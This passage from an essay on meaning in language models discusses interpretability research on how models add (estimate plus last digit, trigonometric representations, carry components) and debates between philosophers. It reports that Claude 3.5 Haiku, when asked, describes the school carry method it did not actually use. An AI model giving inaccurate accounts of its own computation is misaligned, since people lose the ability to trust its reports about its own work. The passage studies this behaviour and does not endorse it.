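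These proposals would reveal the wolf classifier's mistake and help Bender and Koller's octopus learn what "coconut" refers to. They help less when all of a model's answers already match ours. One stated goal is communication "functionally equivalent" to communication between people, which our imaginary model has already achieved. Photographs would not settle whether the model's word "apple" means apples or undetached apple parts, because a photograph of an apple shows both.

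### How a model adds 36 and 59

Two speakers who give the same answers might still reach them differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One process estimates that the answer is roughly between 88 and 97. Another, running in parallel, works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

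When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. This method is correct, but the model didn't use it. It presumably learned the explanation from texts in which people explain addition, while it developed its own way of calculating during training.

Wrong answers might not reveal the difference. Someone who forgot to carry would answer 85, and so would the model if its estimate were ten too low, between 78 and 87.

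Researchers have found that other models add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and propose that the models add them much as one turns the hand of a clock. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, describes a model that splits addition into several smaller problems and solves them in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. These remainders show only that the sum ends in 4, so the model needs further information to distinguish 14 from 24.

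Two papers from 2026 suggest that some networks do something closer to carrying. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* studied networks trained on five-digit addition and found that separate components added pairs of digits and dealt with the carry. But the networks produced the leftmost digit first, whereas children learn to start on the right. *The Shape of Addition* examined Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and found that the sum of a column's digits and the information about the carry became readable at about the same layer, which suggests that the model works out both together. In one analysis of its errors, 657 of 705 were off by one, as we would expect if it usually added the digits correctly and got the carry wrong.

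### Whether a different method means a different concept

Ana may add 36 and 59 by rounding 59 up to 60, getting 96 and taking 1 away. If her teacher asks how she did it, she may say that she carried the one, because that is the explanation she learned to give. She has misdescribed her calculation, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't mean plus by "+". Her concept also doesn't change if she does carry the one in her next sum. So the model's unusual method of adding and its false description of that method don't show that it lacks the concept of addition.

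The explanation is a false account of what happened in Ana's head or in the network, but it is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, and anyone can check it. If Ana can give this reason and answer questions about it, she shows that she understands addition, however she reached the answer this time.

Ana and the model may still differ in self-knowledge, but that would not be a difference in their knowledge of numbers. Ana might remember the rounding if her teacher pressed her, while the model might just repeat the school method. However, Fenoglio cites research suggesting that models have a limited and unreliable ability to detect their own internal states.

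A method matters more because it affects what a speaker would answer in cases nobody has tested, such as the very long sums that Warren discussed. A model that combines a rough estimate with the last digit may do well with two-digit numbers and fail with twenty-digit ones, and testing only two-digit sums wouldn't reveal this. An examiner who knows the method has a better idea of which cases to test. In the haiku example, an examiner who had seen how the model counted syllables would have known to try a poem with a number in figures.

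Errors can also be a clue to the method. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) looks at "close carries", the places in a sum where models are prone to get the carry wrong. The errors often fit a simple formula, though not for every model. If a model has a chance *p* of failing at each close carry, and the failures are independent, its chance of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 15, that is about 46%. A person who never carried would fail at every close carry. Where the formula fits, the errors therefore suggest a method that usually works but occasionally fails at random, rather than one that consistently computes a different function.

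When a model writes out its arithmetic, the carry it writes down may also guide its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a test in which the researchers change the written carry into one column and leave the rest of the working alone. If the next digit changes to match, the model is using the carry, not just writing it down.

### Which observations could divide the views

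Some findings would matter to one view and not to another.

| Observation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| The name "Peano" in a model's output has no connection with anyone's earlier use of it. | Mandelkern and Linzen would have no reason to say that it refers to Peano. Piantadosi and Hill would still ask about its role. |
| A network has separate states for the two kinds of bat, and swapping them changes its output accordingly. | This would support Piantadosi and Hill, and would undermine one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying that models have intentions. |
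| The states that do a model's adding have no connection with those behind its use of "add" and "carry". | Piantadosi and Hill would have to say that its word "add" lacks part of the role that ours has. Mandelkern and Linzen could ignore this. |
| An institution lets people challenge a model as a member and makes it bear the consequences of its mistakes. | This might satisfy Fenoglio. It would change nothing for the others. |

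More answers that match ours would not settle the disagreement over whether a model's words mean what ours do. Mandelkern and Linzen count a model's ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it belongs to our linguistic community, and Piantadosi and Hill take success on language tasks as evidence that it has learned conceptual roles. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect the same answers from a good predictor of text, and Fenoglio expects them from a capable system with no position in the practice. Asking the model whether it means apples by "apples" would not help either, since a model trained on our texts would say yes on any of these views.

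Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine people who speak English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but quite different meanings, and who produce texts with the same statistical patterns as ours. A network trained on those texts would end up with the same internal values and outputs as one trained on ours, so no test of the model could detect the difference. Under a reinterpretation like Quine's, which never changes when a sentence is true, speakers of English\* would have no reason to write anything different. A change that made "rain" mean sunshine might alter the texts, because people would write the word on different days. Mandelkern and Linzen would tell us to study the community that wrote the texts, but Quine's linguist did that, and everything the speakers said fitted both interpretations.
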